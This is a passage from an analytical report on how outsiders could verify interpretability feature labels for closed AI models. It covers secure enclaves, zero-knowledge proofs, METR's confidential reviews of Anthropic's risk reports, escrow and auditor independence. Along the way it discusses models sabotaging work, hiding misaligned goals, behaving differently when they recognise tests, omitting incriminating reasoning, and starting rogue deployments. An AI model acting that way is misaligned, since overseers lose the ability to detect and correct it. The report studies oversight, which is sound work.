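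Secure enclaves are also limited in size. NVIDIA supports protected connections among up to eight of its recent GPUs, and the Gemini pilot used one. Trask and colleagues say that the largest models will need protected clusters of many machines, and they leave such clusters to future work.

Unlike a commercial service, a label check doesn't need to be fast. It can run on rented NVIDIA hardware even if customers' requests run on TPUs, although small rounding differences might push a few weak firings across the threshold. Reading a feature requires only the layers up to the one where the feature is, which for the guilt feature is about the first two thirds of the model, but steering requires all the layers.

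### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can remove the need for trusted chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof of inference, in which the developer first publishes commitments to the weights θ and the input x. The developer then publishes the output y with a proof that y = f_θ(x). Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights, and the input can stay secret too. For a label check, y would be the feature's activation, and the developer would also commit to the dictionary. To fake the reading, the developer would then have to break the cryptography rather than a chip's security.

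Checking a proof takes fairly little computation, but producing one takes a lot. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. Proving has since become much faster. The system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

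FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg reports that on a single H100 it proves about 111 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Song estimates that it needs 71 to 93 times the resources an ordinary server needs to process the same text. At Solberg's reported speed, a recall test of 200 passages with 1,024 tokens each would take about half an hour, which is practical. Proving that a list of firings from a billion tokens is complete would take the same GPU more than 100 days.

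For some labels, the length of the text is a bigger obstacle than cost. FlashProve's published results are for windows of 1,024 tokens, but an agent session like the one with the emptied files can run much longer. Both systems also prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is hard to prove. Solberg's whole-number model has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A feature might fire on different text in the whole-number version, so the developer would have to show that the label holds for both versions.

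Methods that need less computation give less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the developer commits to all of the activations, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a randomly chosen path through the network for checking. This catches a developer that runs a different model, but Allen and colleagues note that protecting against one that invents the activations is still an open problem. Each check also reveals some of the weights. Song's system proves random samples of the computation that produced customers' answers, without using a whole-number version of it. With the default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Reading one feature takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run a model, so a developer could fake every reading and stay well within that limit unless the proof always covered the feature's calculation.

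## Confidential review and escrow: METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A developer can also show unpublished evidence to a few outsiders who agree to keep the details secret and publish only their judgement. This arrangement, called confidential review, needs no special hardware, and developers already use it for closed frontier models. The best-documented examples are the reviews by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, of a series of risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One of these reports cites interpretability as supporting evidence, so METR's review of it shows how far confidential review has gone in checking such evidence.

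### What METR saw and what it concluded

The first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was released as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on under its safety policy. It covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and concludes that the risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe, is very low but not negligible.

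For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a critique by another of its teams, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's ability to act autonomously. METR also sent an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or deny, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous capability. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by publication, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

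One interview is a weak test of the checklist's answers. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer is wrong and one in five relevant employees knows enough to contradict it. A single interview would then have a 20% chance of exposing the error, while ten interviews would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

METR's written questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not directly verify some other claims, including Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown, and had to take the company's word for them. METR agreed that the risk was low, with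 three significant and nine minor issues outstanding.

METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, was published in March 2026 and covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR another internal critique and five passages missing from the public version of the risk report, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also said that several supporting claims were weak, and that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

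METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, was harsher. METR used additional unpublished material and some it had kept from an earlier review. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey about what the model could do, and METR found that the company had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and would probably have rejected it if the report had been METR's only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

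Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal report alone and called the review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they found the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version gave them a worse impression of its monitoring than the public evidence did. Readers of the review know that these examples exist but can't judge whether the reviewers interpreted them correctly.

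METR had much deeper access for a review of another section of the same report, published in November. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

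In four of these five reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion more readily than the arguments for it, so someone who read only the verdicts would miss most of what the reviewers found.

### What METR could check about interpretability

The Opus 4.6 report makes four general claims against sabotage risk. The second is that Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. The assessment drew on simulated scenarios, "interpretability investigations", monitoring and external testing. METR agreed with the claim and rated both the reasoning and the information behind it as sufficient.

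That rating is not a check of any feature label. METR's comments on the claim concern the model's personality training, how much misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals, a test of covert side tasks, and refusals to help with safety research, and none concerns interpretability. The unpublished evidence that METR lists does not include features, activating examples or a dictionary, and the review mentions no attempt to examine them. METR could read Anthropic's account and ask questions about it, but there is no sign that it could test the labels itself.

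The claim is also narrow, because an assessment that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have detected a problem had there been one. Anthropic addresses this in its third claim, that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment. METR was uncertain about that claim, mainly because the model might recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them.

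A simple calculation shows how much depends on the third claim. Suppose there is a 5% chance, before the assessment, that a model has dangerous goals. Let r be the chance that the assessment would detect them, and assume that it never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has such goals is

P = 0.05(1 − r) / (0.05(1 − r) + 0.95)

If r is 0.9, the clean result lowers the chance from 5% to about 0.5%. If r is 0.2, the chance is still about 4%. How much a search for worrying features can raise r depends on the features' recall, which is how often they fire when the model has the goals in question. A reviewer who doesn't know this recall can't tell how much the interpretability work adds to the assessment.

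The same gap may matter for later reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the one METR reviewed in October and November, uses the alignment assessment as part of its evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely.

Anthropic could close much of this gap without inventing a new procedure. In 2025 it gave METR sample data from its alignment tests, so it could also give reviewers a random sample of a feature's firings. Reviewers could send their own passages for Anthropic to run, and watch while its staff did so. They could also adapt METR's checklist to a label. For the guilt feature in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic would confirm or deny statements such as these:

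- The feature was on the watch list before anyone read the transcript with the emptied files.
- Nobody examined another feature for the same episode and left it out of the card.
- The label has not changed since someone first wrote it.
- Anthropic has run no steering experiment on the feature that it hasn't reported.
- The published examples come from the same snapshot and dictionary as the firing in the transcript.

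Reviewers would then put the same questions privately to the researchers who did the work. This gives confidential review an advantage over a hosted service or an enclave, which can show what a feature does but not what the researchers tried before choosing it.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tested models itself for a separate project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The report assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and a wide range of unpublished information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments,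 but not the means to make them highly robust.

This access was a clear advance on reading a company's report, since METR could choose its own tasks and watch what the models did. It would have been little help in checking a feature label, because written reasoning is part of a model's output and the access METR describes does not include activations, a dictionary or steering. Charnock and colleagues place queries and written reasoning in AL1, the shallowest of their three levels.

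Anthropic has since expanded METR's access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

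If those systems include the tools Anthropic's researchers use to examine features, METR could now check a label more thoroughly than any outsider has for a closed model. Two of the exclusions could limit this. A sample of firings from real agent sessions contains customer data, so METR might have to use sessions run by Anthropic's staff instead. A dictionary's weights reveal the width of the model's layer, so Anthropic could treat them as part of the architecture. METR could still read a feature's activations without seeing the weights, if the agreement allowed it.

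### Who controls the published text

Confidential review involves two kinds of redaction. The developer removes material from its own report, and it may also remove material from the review.

METR judges the first kind of redaction by what the developer removed, whether its stated reasons hold up, whether it fairly balanced them against the public's interest, and whether the missing material affects any of METR's disagreements with the report. In 2025, METR attested that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. The only redactions that affected METR's assessment removed estimates of the growth in computing power and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. In March 2026, METR found all five redactions reasonable on balance, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside.

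These criteria cover only what a developer wrote down and then removed. METR notes that Anthropic also told it things privately that never appeared in the report, and that METR did not review whether each one should have. The most important omission for a feature label would probably be of this kind. If a researcher looked at 40 features, labelled one "guilt" and never mentioned the other 39, the published page would show no redaction.

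The terms for METR's own text have changed from one publication to the next:

| Publication | Developers' rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Review before publication, to prevent leaks | Anthropic made no changes |
| March 2026 review | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about training |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redaction of company information and silent withdrawal, but no approval of the report | METR noted removals only where it considered them highly relevant |
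| October 2026 review | Redaction and a veto | No redactions, but minor changes after Anthropic's feedback |
| November 2026 review | Redaction of unpublished information | METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether findings depended on them |

Anthropic says that under the new arrangement it can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. NDTV reports that these terms apply to the deepest of three planned tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier will also be able to publish without approval, but those in the first tier will need Anthropic's permission.

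Even when no one can veto a reviewer's report, redactions can remove important material from it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR as saying in its November findings that the redactions included some of the results that most informed its conclusions about risk. It is much better that METR could tell readers this than say nothing, but they still can't weigh those results.

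As with hosted access, the developer should have no right to block the result of a label check. Before anyone runs the test, the two sides could agree in the contract which figures will be published, and allow redactions only to the reviewer's comments on private transcripts.

### Escrow as a dated deposit

A confidential review covers only the questions that one team thought to ask at the time. Under escrow, the developer would deposit the evidence with a neutral custodian, who would release or test it only under agreed conditions. For a feature label, the deposit would need to include the model snapshot, the dictionary, the text collection that the published examples came from, and a log of how researchers selected the feature.

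Companies have long used a similar arrangement for software. A business that depends on a supplier's program may ask the supplier to deposit the source code with an escrow firm, which releases it to the business if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Escrow firms also offer to test the deposit by building the program from it, because missing files might otherwise go unnoticed until the business needs them.

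For labels, the equivalent event would be a dispute. Suppose in 2028 a researcher found good reason to think the guilt feature responds to any apology. Anthropic might no longer run Mythos Preview by then, and might have deleted the snapshot the label came from. A published hash would prove that a file was the original, but it wouldn't oblige the company to keep or produce it. A custodian with a working copy of the model could run the researcher's sample apologies through it and report how often the feature fired.

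The agreement has to specify who can demand such a test. The deposit adds little if the developer must consent each time, but if anyone can demand a test, the custodian will spend its time on trivial requests. A small independent panel could decide on requests, with regulators and courts able to order a test directly.

Developers would worry most about theft, because the custodian would hold the weights of a frontier model. One remedy is to encrypt the deposit and split the key k so that nobody can open it alone. A standard method, due to the cryptographer Adi Shamir, picks a random number a and computes points on a line:

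s(x) = k + ax (mod p)

Here p is a prime number, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The custodian could receive s(1), the developer s(2) and a regulator s(3). Any two shares determine the line and therefore k, while one share is compatible with every possible key. For example, with p = 11, k = 7 and a = 5, the shares are 1, 6 and 0. Someone with the first two can find the slope, 6 − 1 = 5, and then the key, 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 mod 11. Real keys are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same. The custodian and the regulator could open the deposit even if the developer refused. A thief who broke into the custodian's computers would get the encrypted file and one share, which is not enough to decrypt it.

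Before anyone encrypts the file, someone has to run the model in it to confirm that it is the right one, as is done with software. The custodian could try to reproduce the feature's published firing on the transcript with the emptied files, and compare the snapshot's outputs with the developer's records from that time.

The selection log is the hardest part to get right. A log that researchers write after an incident is just their account of what they did. It is worth more if their software records each search as it happens, and if each entry is tied to the one before:

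h_i = Hash(entry_i, h_{i−1})

If the developer deposits the latest hash every day, it can't later delete or insert an entry without changing every hash that follows. But it could still run searches with software that keeps no log. Interviews with staff are the best available check on that, so escrow works better alongside confidential review than instead of it.

A developer that refuses to deposit its weights could instead deposit the text collection and the relevant layer's recorded activations on that text. The custodian could then check the published firings and draw a random sample to measure precision. It could not run new text through the model, so it could not steer the model or measure recall on cases missing from the collection. It would also have to trust that the activations came from the real model.

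### A custodian that reruns the analysis

In the other use of escrow, the custodian repeats the developer's analysis before publication, without waiting for a dispute, and certifies that it gives the stated result.

The French agency cascad, which academics set up in 2019, does this for research on confidential data. Many economists in France work with tax and employment records that they can use only inside a secure system, so a journal's referees can't get the data to repeat the analysis. A cascad reviewer works inside the same system, so the records never leave it. The reviewer runs the author's code on the same records, compares the output with the tables in the article, and issues a certificate that shows the journal whether the results are reproducible.

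A custodian could follow the same steps for a system card. It would load the snapshot and dictionary, run the transcript, and confirm that the cited feature fires on the stated tokens. It would then scan the text collection to confirm that the published examples are the strongest ones. This would rule out fabrication and clerical errors, such as examples from the wrong dictionary.

The certificate would not show whether the label is right. An economist's code can reproduce every number in an article that draws the wrong conclusion from them, and an exact rerun of Anthropic's analysis would reproduce its choice of examples. So the custodian should also run tests that the developer didn't design, such as checking the label against a random sample of the feature's firings and against passages supplied by an outside checker. These tests take little extra work once the custodian has the material.

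No developer appears to have deposited a feature dictionary with a neutral custodian for either purpose. Developers would have to let someone else hold a usable copy of the model, and so far nothing requires them to. Storage would not be a problem, since a model with a trillion weights fits on a single large disk.

### How much assurance a label check would give

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. As the levels rise, they take less for granted and look at more of the organisation. The levels describe audits of a company's safety and security as a whole, so a test of one label could only ever be part of one. The right-hand column therefore applies the scheme by analogy:

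| Level | What the audit involves | A comparable label check |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system; the peak of practice in January 2026 | The reviewer reads the developer's evidence for the label and asks questions |
| AAL-2 | More unpublished information, less reliance on the company's statements, a wider view of its risks | The reviewer samples firings, runs its own passages and steering tests, and interviews researchers |
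| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still; not yet feasible | A custodian or enclave runs the tests on material whose origin it has confirmed |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception; not yet feasible | The same, repeated for each model version, with a selection log that the developer can't evade |

On this scale, METR's treatment of the interpretability claim in March 2026 was at or below the first level. The second seems achievable for a team with employee-like access. A full AAL-3 audit isn't feasible, but parts of the third level may be, because checking a single label is a much smaller task than auditing a company. The fourth isn't achievable for either labels or companies, because nobody can yet show that a developer did no relevant work outside the records.

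*Frontier AI Auditing* also argues that audit findings should expire when their assumptions no longer hold. This suits feature labels well because a feature's effects can change during training. A certificate for a label on one snapshot of a model should therefore expire when the developer applies the label to another snapshot.

The proposal's lead author works at the auditing non-profit AVERI, and several co-authors are from METR and Apollo Research. They have a stake in the proposal and are likely to favor audits, but the levels are no less useful for comparing reviews.

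### Choosing and paying the reviewer

Anthropic picks the organisations that review it, which experts quoted by Reuters see as a threat to the reviewers' independence. The same story reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic says in its criteria that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but a reviewer without equity may still want to be invited back.

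METR says that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected the design of the Frontier Risk Report and some of the judgements in it. It let companies withdraw silently, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

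For audits in general, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Stronger measures are practical for label checks because each check is short and much like the others. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns each label at random to one of several qualified teams. Setting the passing mark beforehand would also give the team fewer chances to be lenient.

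None of this is currently binding. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but its own policy is weaker. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, points out that the policy only commits Anthropic to work towards a practice of seeking public outside review of its risk reports. A company that disliked a reviewer's findings about its labels could leave labels out of the next review.

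### Scarce expertise and verdicts that readers cannot repeat

Few people can judge both a company's safety case and the statistics of sparse autoencoders. A team with limited time may reasonably focus on the largest risks and give feature labels only a few minutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests subcontracting and consortia when one organisation lacks some of the skills. A reviewer like METR could hand the labels to a university group under the same confidentiality agreement. Experts could also write the test once, including its sampling rules and grading instructions, and leave a custodian to run it. The custodian would then need their help mainly when a result was unclear.

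Even when a reviewer is expert and independent, readers have to trust a verdict they can't reproduce. METR reduces this problem by showing its reasoning. It quotes the passages it disagrees with, grades each issue as minor, significant or critical, and says where private information changed its mind. When Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report in response to criticism, METR published reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the earlier one, so readers can see which faults the company fixed only after an outsider pointed them out. But readers who think METR misjudged a private document still can't check.

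Escrow would let a second team repeat the work. Suppose the first team measures the guilt feature's recall at 60% on 200 passages, and the second team writes 200 of its own without seeing the first set. If the two sets are equally hard, the results will rarely differ by more than about 10 points by chance. A larger gap would suggest that one set was harder or that one of the teams made a mistake. The teams could exchange passages and rerun the test to find out which.
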